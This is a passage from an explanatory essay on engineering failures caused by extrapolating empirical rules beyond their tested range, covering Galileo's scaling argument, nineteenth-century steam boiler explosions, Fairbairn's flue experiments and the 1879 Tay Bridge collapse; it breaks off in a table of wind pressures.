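# Engineering disasters from extrapolating empirical rules beyond their tested range

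## Empirical rules and the range in which they were tested

An empirical rule in engineering is a design rule based on past results, without an explanation of why it works or where it stops working. People have built by such rules for most of history, and most of what they built stood. Some disasters, though, came after engineers applied a rule to something larger, slimmer, more heavily loaded or longer in service than anything they had tried it on. Possible examples include the steam boiler explosions of the nineteenth century, the collapses of three bridges (the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940) and the loss of several de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, although extrapolation may not explain all of them. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers enlarge their systems by methods that nobody can fully explain.

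The simplest empirical rule is to build a large structure in the same proportions as a small one that stood. In 1766 Caspar Walter, a master carpenter who ran the waterworks of Augsburg, published a treatise on bridges in which he used a load test on a one-twentieth-scale wooden model to calculate the real bridge's dimensions and carrying capacity by direct proportion. *Models in civil engineering from ancient times to the Industrial Revolution* (Bühler, 2021) recounts how the mathematician Leonhard Euler read the treatise and explained the mistake. A bridge twenty times as long, wide and deep as its model contains 8,000 times as much timber (20 × 20 × 20), but each of its beams has only 400 times the cross-section (20 × 20). The bridge's own weight therefore puts twenty times as much force on each square centimetre of wood, so the bridge can collapse even if the model easily passed its test.

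### Terms

The *tested range* of a rule is the set of sizes, proportions, loads, conditions and durations over which someone has checked it. *Extrapolation* means using the rule outside that range. A baker who has checked that his cake takes forty minutes in only one size of tin is extrapolating if he uses the same baking time for a bigger tin.

Engineers have not always recorded the range along with the rule. Two ancient writers on artillery, Philon of Byzantium and Heron of Alexandria, wrote that the spring of an arrow-shooting catapult (a bundle of twisted sinew) should be one-ninth as thick as the arrow was long. Bühler notes that they gave no range of sizes over which this held. Their rule for stone-throwers was more complex but also empirical. The spring's diameter in dactyls (about 19 millimetres each) was 1.1 times the cube root of 100*M*, where *M* is the stone's weight in minas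 (about 0.44 kilograms each). A 10-mina stone therefore needs a spring of 11 dactyls, and a stone eight times as heavy needs one of 22.

A *failure mode* is one way in which a structure or system can fail, such as bursting, buckling or cracking. A kitchen chair may fail because a leg snaps, a glued joint opens or the whole chair tips over, and thicker legs help only with the snapping. *Stress* is force divided by the area of material that carries it, which is why a walker sinks into snow in boots but stays on top of it in snowshoes. The *factor of safety* is the load that would cause failure divided by the load expected in service. If a shelf holds 20 kilograms of books and would break at 100, its factor of safety is 5, but if its brackets would pull out of the wall at 30 kilograms, the factor is only 1.5.

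A *proof test* is a single loading above the service load, made to show that an object is strong enough. For example, a parent might hang from a branch before tying a child's swing to it. A proof test can reveal a danger of *buckling*, in which a part under compression suddenly bends sideways or caves in, often well below its crushing strength. A plastic ruler pressed between the palms bows out long before the plastic crushes. A proof test is a poor guide to *fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each of which the part could bear once. A paper clip bent back and forth eventually breaks from fatigue, but the first bend gives no sign that it will.

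### Galileo's argument about size

Galileo explained why the rule of equal proportions fails in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue among three friends. Michael Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reproduces the opening pages, which concern the shipyard at Venice. An old workman there has told the friends that shipwrights use heavier props and scaffolding to launch a big vessel because it may break apart under its own weight. Sagredo does not believe the general principle behind this. He reasons that mechanics rests on geometry and that a triangle has the same properties at any size, so a large machine with the same proportions as a sound small one should be just as sound. Salviati, who argues Galileo's case, replies that the workman was right.

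Under the square-cube law, doubling a stone column's height, width and depth doubles the stress at its foot, because its weight increases eightfold while its cross-sectional area increases fourfold.

A beam bends under its own weight, which makes the calculation more complicated, but the result is the same. Let a square rod of length *L* and thickness *d* stick out horizontally from a wall, and let *γ* be the weight of a cubic metre of the wood. The rod weighs *γLd*². That weight acts, on average, halfway along the rod, so its turning effect at the wall is *γL*²*d*²/2. In modern theory, the greatest stress in a square rod is the turning effect multiplied by 6/*d*³, or 3*γL*²/*d*. If a builder multiplies both *L* and *d* by *k*, the stress is multiplied by *k*²/*k* = *k*.

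Galileo's own example was a rod a hundred times as long as it is broad. Suppose its wood weighs 6,000 newtons per cubic metre and breaks at a stress of 36 newtons per square millimetre. Four rods of this shape then compare as follows.

| Length | Thickness | Own weight | Cross-section | Stress at the wall | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 cm | 4.8 N | 4 cm² | 3.6 N/mm² | 10 |
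| 4 m | 4 cm | 38.4 N | 16 cm² | 7.2 N/mm² | 5 |
| 10 m | 10 cm | 600 N | 100 cm² | 18 N/mm² | 2 |
| 20 m | 20 cm | 4,800 N | 400 cm² | 36 N/mm² | 1 |

A structure that carries only its own weight and has a factor of safety of *n* fails at *n* times its size. The smallest rod, for example, has a factor of safety of ten and fails when enlarged ten times. Galileo proved that for a given shape and material, exactly one size can only just support its own weight. Any larger size breaks, and any smaller one has strength to spare.

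Scaling up a beam also reduces the added load it can carry relative to its own weight. A piece of timber that can just carry ten others like itself, spread along its length, is holding up eleven times its own weight. At double the size, it can hold up only five and a half times its own weight, which leaves room for four and a half beams like itself. To keep the same factor of safety, a rod must change its proportions, becoming four times as thick at twice the length and nine times as thick at three times the length. *Two New Sciences* includes a drawing of a giant animal's bone, enlarged by this kind of reasoning, that is extremely thick for its length.

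### Four ways of leaving the tested range

A design can move outside the tested range through a change in size, proportions, or operating conditions, or through the passage of time or repeated loading.

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and of history at Duke University, gave several short examples in *Patterns of Failure* (2006), an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction. The pyramid at Meidum rose more steeply than any before it, and its success appears to have encouraged the Egyptians to change the proportions further by starting a still steeper one at Dahshur. Petroski infers a collapse during construction from the great heaps of debris around the base at Dahshur and from the change in slope, about halfway up, from 54 degrees to 43.

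London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge, shows how operating conditions can expose a failure mode that the design did not consider. Its designers allowed for the up-and-down force of people's feet, but walkers also push slightly to each side. When crowds came in 2000, the bridge swayed so far sideways that people clutched the rails. Nothing broke, but the bridge closed three days after it opened, and engineers later fitted dampers. Petroski also mentions the Liberty ships of the Second World War, whose welded hulls broke up in situations that would not have threatened riveted ships. Those ships fit the fourfold division badly because the novelty lay in the joints, and shipbuilders' record with rivets was weak evidence about welds.

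Unlike the other variables, time can take a structure beyond its tested range without anyone making a decision. If a bridge has carried ten thousand trains, the next train is strictly an extrapolation, though usually a harmless one. Cracks and rust can increase the risk each year, even though the drawings stay the same.

Designs often depart from the tested range in several ways at once. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) summarises Paul Sibly's 1977 study of large metal bridge failures, which found longer spans, slimmer shapes, growing confidence in analysis or shrinking factors of safety in the years before each failure.

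### Models, similarity and fitted curves

Engineers nevertheless routinely extrapolate from small models, and with good reason. According to Bühler, the Roman architectural writer Vitruvius observed that some dimensions of a model scale up directly and others do not. Similarity theory makes that observation systematic. An engineer lists the quantities that govern the behaviour and combines them into dimensionless numbers, which are ratios in which all the units cancel. If the model and the full-size object have the same value for every such number that matters, they will behave alike, and the engineer can convert a measurement on one into a prediction for the other.

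Whether the rod in the wall breaks depends on its weight per cubic metre *γ*, length *L*, breaking stress *σ* and shape. The first three combine into the number *γL*/*σ*. In a rod a hundred times as long as it is thick, the stress at the wall is 300*γL*, so every rod of that shape breaks when *γL*/*σ* reaches 1/300. The 2-metre rod has only a tenth of that value. If an experimenter hangs nine times the rod's own weight (about 43 newtons) evenly along it, the effect is the same as making the wood ten times heavier, and the rod breaks. This shows that a 20-metre rod of the same shape and wood would break under its own weight, though nobody has ever built one.

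Walter's one-twentieth scale model should likewise have carried nineteen times its own weight, spread over its parts, before any load was added. The load representing a cart on the real bridge should then have been one four-hundredth of the cart's weight. Holzer (2010) remarks in *Hölzerne Bogenbrücken und Modellstatik von Perrault bis Euler* that by the time Euler had worked out precisely how to use such tests, the great age of bridge models was over and calculation was replacing them.

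One difficulty with the method is that matching two dimensionless numbers may require incompatible models. A ship model at 1/25 scale must move at one-fifth of the ship's speed to make waves of the right shape, but at twenty-five times the ship's speed, in the same water, to reproduce the friction. Naval architects therefore match the waves and calculate the friction separately, which they can do because they know which effects are at work.

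A curve fitted to data provides no such knowledge. Suppose a second experimenter cuts rods of the same shape, between half a metre and one metre long, and hangs weights from the free end until each rod breaks. On the figures above, the true breaking load in newtons is 6*L*² − 0.3*L*³, where the second term is half the weight of the rod. The experimenter finds that 6*L*² fits all the results to within about 5 per cent, which is less than the usual variation between pieces of wood, so the rule works well for these rods. But it predicts a breaking load of 600 newtons at 10 metres, where the true load is 300, and 2,400 newtons at 20 metres, where the rod can carry no added weight.

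More tests on short rods would have made the engineer more certain of the curve without showing him how long rods behave. He could have fitted a curve with a cubic term, but the term hardly affects the data at these lengths, and he would only have known to include it by considering the rod's weight. Many curves agree inside the tested range and diverge outside it, so an engineer cannot choose between them from the fit alone.

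### Theories have a range too

Late Gothic builders made the wall of a choir one-tenth as thick as the span of its vault and the buttress three-tenths of the span deep, whatever the size of the church. Their cathedrals still stand, although the square-cube law implies that such a rule should fail as buildings get larger. Galileo had concluded from this law that palaces and temples of enormous size were impossible, but *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) argues that he went too far.

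The law concerns strength, but a masonry arch is far more likely to fail from instability. The weight of the stones passes down through the arch along a path called the line of thrust, and the arch stands if that path can stay inside the masonry. Enlarging the whole arch in proportion increases all the weights by the same factor, so the path keeps the same position relative to the stones. A semicircular arch of any ordinary size therefore needs a thickness of about one-eighteenth of its span, and prudent builders doubled that. Huerta, in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, adds that masons could safely scale up what they learned from small models for the same reason.

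Crushing does eventually limit an arch's span. For medium sandstone and an arch of twice the minimum thickness, Huerta calculates that the factor of safety against crushing stays at five or more up to a span of 128 metres, and that the stone would crush at 640 metres. The dome of St Peter's in Rome spans 42 metres. The builders' empirical rule therefore had a very wide range, and someone had applied the theory outside its own range.

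Galileo also treated the lower edge of his beam as a hinge and assumed that every fibre above it resists with its full strength, so his formula makes a rectangular beam three times as strong as the modern elastic formula does. He still correctly found that strength varies with the width times the square of the depth, divided by the length. Tardini's *Evaluating the Load Bearing Capacity of Wood Elements in Early 19th Century France* also finds this relation in a manuscript at the French school of bridge engineers. Galileo's error therefore did not affect his argument about size, but it would have been serious for anyone who used his formula to choose a beam.

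Galileo's treatment of ropes is less reliable. Simplicio, the third friend, suggests that a long rope is weaker than a short one, and Salviati persuades him otherwise by arguing that the pull at the breaking point is the same however much rope lies on either side. That is correct if every part of the rope is equally strong, but a real rope has weak places scattered along its length, and a forty-metre rope is more likely to contain a bad one than a two-metre rope. Galileo had stated his assumption that matter is unchangeable and always the same. The main advantage of a theory over a bare rule is that it states such assumptions, so an engineer can compare them with the job in hand, although this doesn't help with an effect that nobody has yet thought of.

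To judge any of the disasters, one has to know what the rule was, the range in which it had been tested, what it left out and what warnings the engineers had. One also has to consider explanations other than extrapolation, because bad iron, careless work or an unread inspection report can cause a structure to fail well inside the tested range.

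## Steam boiler explosions in the nineteenth century

Steam boilers went beyond their tested range mainly because operating pressures rose. The engines that James Watt and Matthew Boulton sold in the late eighteenth century needed little pressure, because they drew most of their power from the partial vacuum that forms when steam condenses. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8 pounds per square inch for such engines on American steamboats. High-pressure engines appeared at the start of the nineteenth century. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that Richard Trevithick's first locomotive ran at about 50 pounds in 1804, and the American inventor Oliver Evans patented a high-pressure engine the same year. High-pressure engines were light, powerful and cheap, which suited steamboats on the Mississippi and the Ohio, where the currents were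 strong and the water was shallow. Pressures on those rivers began at 50 to 125 pounds and passed 200 by the mid-1850s.

In Britain, the engineer William Fairbairn, in *On the Resistance of Tubes to Collapse* (1858), described a general rise in steam pressure from 10 pounds to 50, and in some cases to 150. He complained that knowledge of boiler construction had not kept up. Boilermakers mostly set the proportions by custom, though a few written rules existed. An early treatise, *The steam engine*, calculated the thickness of a boiler's upper plates from the load on the safety valve and the boiler's size. But there were no common standards, and each manufacturer designed as he saw fit.

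### The bursting rule

The stress in a boiler's shell is easy to calculate. Suppose that a cylindrical boiler has length *ℓ*, diameter *D* and plates of thickness *t*, and that it holds steam at pressure *p*. Imagine a flat cut along its length that divides it into an upper and a lower half. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force of *pDℓ*, which is the pressure times the area of the rectangle inside the cut. Two strips of plate, one on each side, hold the halves together, and their combined area is 2*tℓ*. Dividing the force by the area gives

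stress = *pD* / (2*t*).

The length cancels out, so a long boiler should burst at the same pressure as a short one. Fairbairn checked this with two lead pipes three inches across. The pipe 14½ inches long burst at 374 pounds per square inch, and the pipe 31 inches long burst at 364.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the usual boiler on the western rivers as a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in its shell was 100 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or 8,400 pounds per square inch. Fairbairn gave the strength of good boiler plate as 51,520 pounds per square inch, which makes the factor of safety about six. The true factor was lower because the seams were weaker than the plate. Fairbairn found that a single-riveted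 seam was only 56 per cent as strong as solid plate, and a double-riveted seam 70 per cent.

| Steam pressure (lb/sq in) | Stress in the shell (lb/sq in) | Factor of safety, solid plate | Factor of safety, single-riveted seam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 672 | 77 | 43 |
| 50 | 4,200 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 16,800 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The first row applies Watt's steam pressure to a later boiler, but it helps explain why customary methods had worked. With a factor of safety above 40, a boiler would hold even if its maker used plate of half the proper thickness and riveted it badly. Years of safe service at 8 pounds were therefore weak evidence that the same methods would be safe at 100 pounds.

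A boiler's strength also depended on its diameter. For shells of three-eighths-inch plate, Fairbairn calculated a bursting pressure of 708 pounds per square inch at a diameter of 3 feet and 354 at 6 feet. A wider boiler built from the customary plate was therefore weaker.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats the shell as a perfect cylinder of sound, cool metal. Real boilers had seams, and when Fairbairn pumped water into five riveted iron tubes until they burst, every one failed at the joint. Thomson adds that rivet holes concentrate stress and make corrosion more likely. If rust thins a quarter-inch plate to an eighth of an inch, the stress at any given pressure doubles.

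Seams could also deteriorate without rusting. In a lap seam, where one plate overlaps the next, cracks can develop very slowly. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, explains that repeated heating from cold makes the cracking worse. A boiler might therefore pass a proof test when new and burst at its ordinary pressure decades later.

Low water was a more immediate danger. The fire heated the boiler's plates and flues (tubes that carried the hot gases through the water), and the water kept the iron cool. In a steamboat boiler the water usually stood only an inch above the flues, by Bernhardt's account, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, but the fire kept burning. Iron exposed above the water grew red hot and weakened. Langlois and colleagues note that steamboat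 explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The "doctor pump", which could feed a boiler while the boat stood still, solved this problem and came into wide use in the years before 1852.

The bursting rule also does not apply to the flues. Steam inside a shell stretches the metal and pushes it towards a true circle, but steam outside a flue compresses the metal, and once the flue begins to flatten, the pressure flattens it further. This is a form of buckling, and engineers cannot predict it from the iron's tensile strength.

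### Fairbairn's experiments on flues

Engineers also had a rule, which Fairbairn called an "undisputed axiom", that a flue's length did not affect its strength. Most boilermakers believed that flues were considerably stronger than the shell around them. According to Electric Scotland, Fairbairn and John Hetherington had patented a popular boiler design in 1844 that replaced one large flue with two smaller ones.

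His doubts began with tests on two large railway-company boilers, one 35 feet long and the other 25. The longer flues lost their shape under considerably less pressure. The Royal Society and the British Association for the Advancement of Science then asked him to investigate.

Fairbairn set up a cast-iron cylinder 8 feet long, 28 inches across and 2 inches thick in a railway engine-house near Manchester. He placed a closed tube inside it and pumped water into the space around the tube until the tube caved in. A pipe connected the inside of the tube to the open air, as in a real flue, so that trapped air could not help support it. Most of the tubes were made of iron plate 0.043 inches thick, with rigid ends, and they usually collapsed with a loud bang. The results for this thickness included the following.

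| Diameter | Length | Pressure at collapse (lb/sq in) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in | 19 in | 137 and 170 |
| 4 in | 40 in | 65 |
| 4 in | 60 in | 43 |
| 4 in, with two rigid rings | 60 in | 140 |
| 8 in | 40 in | 31 |
| 12 in | 60 in | 12.5 |

Doubling a tube's length roughly halved its strength, and so did doubling its diameter. Adding two rigid rings, which divided a 60-inch tube into three short sections, made it about three times as strong. Tubes that were not round were much weaker. A 9-inch tube with a lap seam, which put it a quarter of an inch out of round, collapsed at 262 pounds, while a similar tube whose edges met flush collapsed at 378 pounds. An oval tube failed at 127.5 pounds, less than a third of what a round tube of about the same size and thickness could bear.

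To turn these results into a formula, Fairbairn reasoned that the total force on a tube grows with pressure, length and diameter, while the plate's resistance to crumpling grows with some power of its thickness. By comparing the thin tubes with three thicker ones, he put that power at 2.19 and arrived at

*P* = 806,300 × *k*^2.19 / (*LD*),

where *P* is the collapsing pressure in pounds per square inch, *k* the thickness in inches, *L* the length in feet and *D* the diameter in inches. For the 60-inch tube of 4 inches diameter the formula gives 41 pounds, against 43 in the experiment. It was still an empirical rule, but Fairbairn published its range alongside it: lengths of at least 1.5 feet and probably no more than 10.

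He then applied it to an ordinary boiler 30 feet long and 7 feet across, with flues 3 feet in diameter and three-eighths-inch plate throughout. The shell would burst at 303 pounds per square inch, but the flues would collapse at about 87. A collapsing flue could wreck the whole boiler, so the shell's extra strength was useless.

Fairbairn acknowledged that a 30-foot flue was three times his limit, and he used the two railway boilers as a check. Their flues were 42 inches across and had given way at 97 pounds in the 35-foot boiler and 127 pounds in the 25-foot one. A simplified formula, using the square of the thickness, gave 78 and 109 pounds, which erred on the safe side. The power of 2.19 would give 64 and 90 pounds, which is further off. The owners had intended to run both boilers at 40 pounds, so the longer flues had a factor of safety of only 2.4, but they would have passed the customary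 proof test at double the working pressure.

Fairbairn's remedy was to fix two stiff iron rings around a 30-foot flue, which made it behave like three flues of 10 feet. This tripled its strength and brought it back within the range of his experiments.

### The formula beyond its range

Later engineers were less careful about the limit. *The Collapse of Short Thin Tubes* (Carman, 1917), a University of Illinois bulletin, reports that Fairbairn's formula, in one form or another, was the only one available for nearly fifty years, and that engineers generally assumed it held for tubes of every length. Fairbairn may have encouraged this assumption. He reprinted the paper in *Useful Information for Engineers* (1860), and in the preface he recommended the law for "every construction" with tubes under external pressure without repeating the ten-foot limit.

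The formula failed for long tubes. Carman collapsed about 150 tubes of steel, brass and other materials and found that the pressure they withstood levelled off beyond a certain length. In one set of two-inch steel tubes, those about six diameters long collapsed at 1,080 pounds per square inch and those fourteen and a half diameters long at 855. If the pressure had kept falling in inverse proportion to length, as the formula assumed, the longer tubes would have collapsed at about 440.

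Rigid ends help to keep a tube round, but only near the ends. The middle of a long enough tube collapses as though the ends were not there, so extra length makes no further difference. The old axiom was therefore correct for very long tubes, as Fairbairn had allowed it might be. According to theory, the collapsing pressure of a long thin tube is proportional to the cube of the ratio of thickness to diameter, so halving the thickness reduces the strength to one-eighth, compared with one-half for a shell under internal pressure.

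Carman put the change at about six diameters, while Gilbert Cook of the University of Manchester estimated thirteen to eighteen. Fairbairn's 4-inch tubes still followed his law at fifteen diameters, which fits Cook's estimate better.

In this case, extrapolation led to wasted iron rather than weak flues, because the formula underestimated the strength of long tubes. Fairbairn had some evidence for this from the full-size boilers. His successors had less excuse for their confidence, since materials and manufacturing methods had changed so much by 1905 that Carman judged the formula's constants "wholly out of date".

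### The Franklin Institute experiments

Twenty years before Fairbairn's work, many people thought that explosions had little to do with the strength of the plates. Some believed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside an overheated boiler and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that cold water entering a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

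In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about sixty people. Congress told the Treasury to investigate boiler explosions, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. Historians generally regard this funding, about $1,500, as the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute published the first part of its report in 1836.

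Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the two main test boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends, thermometers and gauges. The other was an iron boiler 3 feet long and 1 foot across, set in a brick furnace. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work. His team showed that water did not decompose into explosive gas in a boiler. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. The test boilers were much smaller than a steamboat's, so the pressure might fall by a different amount at full size, but the result removed the main support for the flashing theory.

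The team also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. One still exploded when they raised the pressure gradually. This agrees with the bursting rule, in which the stress depends on the pressure and not on how quickly it rose. An engineer therefore could not rely on a sudden rise in his gauge reading to warn him of an explosion.

The experimenters also tested a safety device that French law required on steamboats, a plug of soft alloy that would melt when a boiler grew too hot. They found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and changed its melting point. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but pressure could not. Meanwhile, Walter Johnson, a Philadelphia chemist and geologist, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

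The findings were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. According to Langlois and colleagues, the Institute's report appeared in its journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000.

### Risk on the western rivers

Estimates of the death toll vary. Langlois and colleagues cite 3,270 deaths in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Bernhardt gives two lower figures for roughly the same period: 2,563, from a steamboat captain who collected reports, and 2,221, from a modern review by the economist David Denault. About four-fifths of the deaths in Denault's count occurred on the western rivers.

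Traffic was growing so fast that a total does not show whether travel was becoming more dangerous. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi therefore divided the number of explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table gives some of their results, with the number of explosions calculated from the rate.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
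|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.596 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 0.024 | 0.475 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 13 | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.040 |

The risk of an explosion on any given journey fell by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852. Newspaper readers would have had the opposite impression, since there were four times as many explosions in 1852 as in 1825, but traffic had grown forty times. Averages are more reliable than single years, which contain few explosions. The rate averaged 0.044 in 1825–29, 0.008 in 1848–52 and 0.002 in 1853–60. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. Most of the improvement came before effective regulation, contrary to the usual story that explosions got out of hand until Congress stepped in, although the rate fell sharply again just after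 the 1852 law.

The economists tested both laws statistically, allowing for the general trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. The 1852 law was associated with a significant drop in explosions and deaths, but doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends all came into use around 1850, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to inspectors. Bernhardt reports that Denault found no proof in an earlier thesis that the inspection service had reduced casualties. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but they did not test this directly in their statistical analysis, and the slow spread of the Franklin Institute's findings counts against any large effect before 1849.

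These figures also limit how much one can blame on extrapolation. Steam pressures rose during the same decades that the risk per mile fell. If higher pressures made boilers more dangerous, better pumps, workmanship and experience more than offset the added danger.

### Ignorance and negligence

Many contemporaries blamed the crews, and the Franklin Institute agreed that negligence and incompetence caused many explosions. Bernhardt quotes an 1830 account of a captain who, when another boat overtook his, jumped on the safety valve and swore to win the race or blow up. Engineers often disabled safety valves, partly because a boat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks. Their apprenticeships could be as short as three months. In December 1850 the engineer of the *Knoxville* turned down a pamphlet on boiler explosions, saying he already understood his business, and the boat blew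 up the same day at New Orleans.

Boiler makers and operators also lacked knowledge. Steamboat engineers knew from experience that explosions went with low water, but they did not know why. Thomson argues that boiler manufacture had moved far ahead of the science behind it. Nancy Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* later compared this history with that of software. Flues are the clearest example of the missing knowledge. A careful crew could keep the water high and the safety valve free and still have a flue much weaker than the shell, because the designer had followed a rule that everyone accepted. Fairbairn feared that investigators had often failed to identify a collapsed flue as the cause of an explosion, because the blast tore the outer shell to pieces and covered the site in debris. Counts of explosions by cause are therefore doubtful and probably attribute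 too few to flues.

Extrapolation explains those flue failures well, and partly explains the failure of shells that boilermakers built to old proportions and owners ran at new pressures. It is a poor explanation where people ignored a danger they knew about. The worst American case was the *Sultana*, which exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865 with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them released prisoners of war. The boat was legally allowed to carry 376 passengers. Thomson puts the deaths at probably more than 1,500. Workmen had just cut out a bulging section of boiler plate and riveted on a thinner piece, a risk that was evident without any new theory of boilers. The official inquiry blamed this repair, low water and the sloshing of water as the boat rolled.

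### Inspection laws and the boiler code

The first federal law followed the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151. *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which would mean more than 180 deaths, but notes that exact figures are impossible.

The Steamboat Act of 1838 required boilers to be inspected twice a year but set no standards for the inspections. Inspectors' only income from the work was the five dollars owners paid them for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued.

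The Act of 1852 created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act also required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case. Langlois and colleagues give the legal maximum pressure as 110 pounds, while Bernhardt gives 150 and says boats commonly ran at 175 to 200.

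A boiler licensed at 110 pounds was tested at 165. On Fairbairn's figures, a 42-inch boiler with single-riveted seams would burst at that pressure only if its quarter-inch plate had worn to less than half its thickness. The test could expose a badly decayed boiler but not show how the metal would behave when the water ran low.

The Act did nothing for factories, and boiler explosions on land became more frequent towards the end of the century. On 20 March 1905, an old standby boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and shot up through the roof. (A history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers gives the date as 10 March.) The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and the investigation attributed the explosion to a hidden defect. Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in nearby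 Lynn in December 1906, and Massachusetts enacted strict boiler rules in 1908.

ASME began work on a general code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a 114-page book. The code set the maximum operating pressure for boilers, the minimum distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of safety valves. It also limited cast-iron boiler headers to 160 pounds. Most of the United States and Canada eventually made the code law. Farm Collector reports that a later provision bars lap-seam boilers more than twenty years old from high-pressure service, however well they have worked.

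## The Tay Bridge collapse of 1879

British bridge engineers of the 1870s had no agreed allowance for wind, so Thomas Bouch, a railway engineer known for cheap construction, had to choose his own when he designed the first Tay Bridge for the North British Railway. The bridge was nearly two miles long, then the longest in the world, and carried a single track across the Firth of Tay to Dundee. On most of its 85 spans, trains ran on top of the girders. Over the shipping channel, where vessels needed 88 feet of headroom at high water, Bouch raised the girders so that trains ran between them. These thirteen "high girders" were 27 feet deep, according to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*, an engineer's website about the collapse.

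In February 1878, Major-General Hutchinson inspected the bridge for the Board of Trade, the government department that approved new railways. He ran six locomotives, coupled together and weighing 73 tons each, across it at 40 miles per hour and found little movement. This was a good test of the bridge under heavy trains, but the weather was fine, so it showed almost nothing about how the bridge would behave in wind. Hutchinson recommended a speed limit of 25 miles per hour and wrote that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind. Passenger trains began running on 1 June.

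A gale was blowing almost directly across the bridge when a train from Edinburgh passed the southern signal cabin at 7.13 on the evening of 28 December 1879. The official account, excerpted by Jacqueline Banerjee for the Victorian Web, relies on John Watt, a railwayman watching from the cabin. He saw sparks fly from the wheels for about three minutes, then a bright flash, then darkness. All thirteen high spans had fallen. The train lay inside the fourth and fifth of them with its throttle fully open and no sign that anyone had braked, so the crew probably had no warning.

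Nobody on the train survived. The official inquiry estimated from the tickets collected before the crossing that 74 or 75 people were aboard. Searchers recovered 46 bodies, and 59 victims are known.

### Bouch's earlier viaducts

Bouch had already built tall iron viaducts at Belah and Deepdale in the Pennines, using cast-iron columns braced with wrought-iron ties. A contemporary treatise praised the detailed engineering of the Belah piers and called the viaduct one of the lightest and cheapest of its kind.

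Thomas Bouch first planned brick piers for the Tay. When bedrock turned out to be much deeper than the trial borings had suggested, he changed to lighter iron piers in the deep part of the river and lengthened the high spans from 200 feet to as much as 245, which reduced the number of piers. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, compare the bridge with the Belah Viaduct. Wikishire's *Tay Bridge* adds details of the column joints.

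| | Belah | High piers of the Tay Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Taller | About 88 feet above high water |
| Load on each pier | Smaller, because the piers were closer together | Nearly 300 tons of girder |
| Base | Wide, with columns leaning well inwards | Narrow, with only the outermost columns leaning slightly |
| Horizontal bracing | Cast-iron girders fitted to the columns | Iron bars that did not fit tightly against the columns |
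| Diagonal ties | Attached to the horizontal girders | Bolted to lugs (projecting ears) on the columns |
| Column joints | Machined to lock together | Apparently unmachined, with undersized bolts |

The Tay piers also had to resist more wind force than one would expect from their height, because each one took the wind on up to 245 feet of girder and on a train. Lengthening a span from 200 feet to 245 increased the wind force on its piers by more than a fifth.

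Bouch knew he was departing from a successful design. In a January 1875 letter, he noted that the contractor, Edgar Gilkes, preferred the column joints used at Belah and Deepdale. When the inquiry asked why he had not copied the Belah bracing, Bouch mentioned changed views about wind, then said the older ties were much more expensive.

### Estimating the pressure of the wind

Engineers could convert wind speed into pressure with a table that John Smeaton had published in 1759. It was roughly equivalent to

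*P* = *V*² / 200,

where *P* is the pressure in pounds per square foot and *V* the wind speed in miles per hour. A wind of 40 miles per hour gives 8 pounds, and one of 80 gives 32.

Choosing a wind speed was difficult. Weather stations usually recorded how many miles of wind passed in an hour, which averaged out the gusts. Pressure gauges registered gusts, but nobody knew whether a gust that struck the gauge's small plate would also cover a whole bridge span. Witnesses at the inquiry gave very different figures.

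| Source | Pressure (lb/sq ft) |
|---|---|
| Robert Stephenson, for the Britannia Bridge | 20 |
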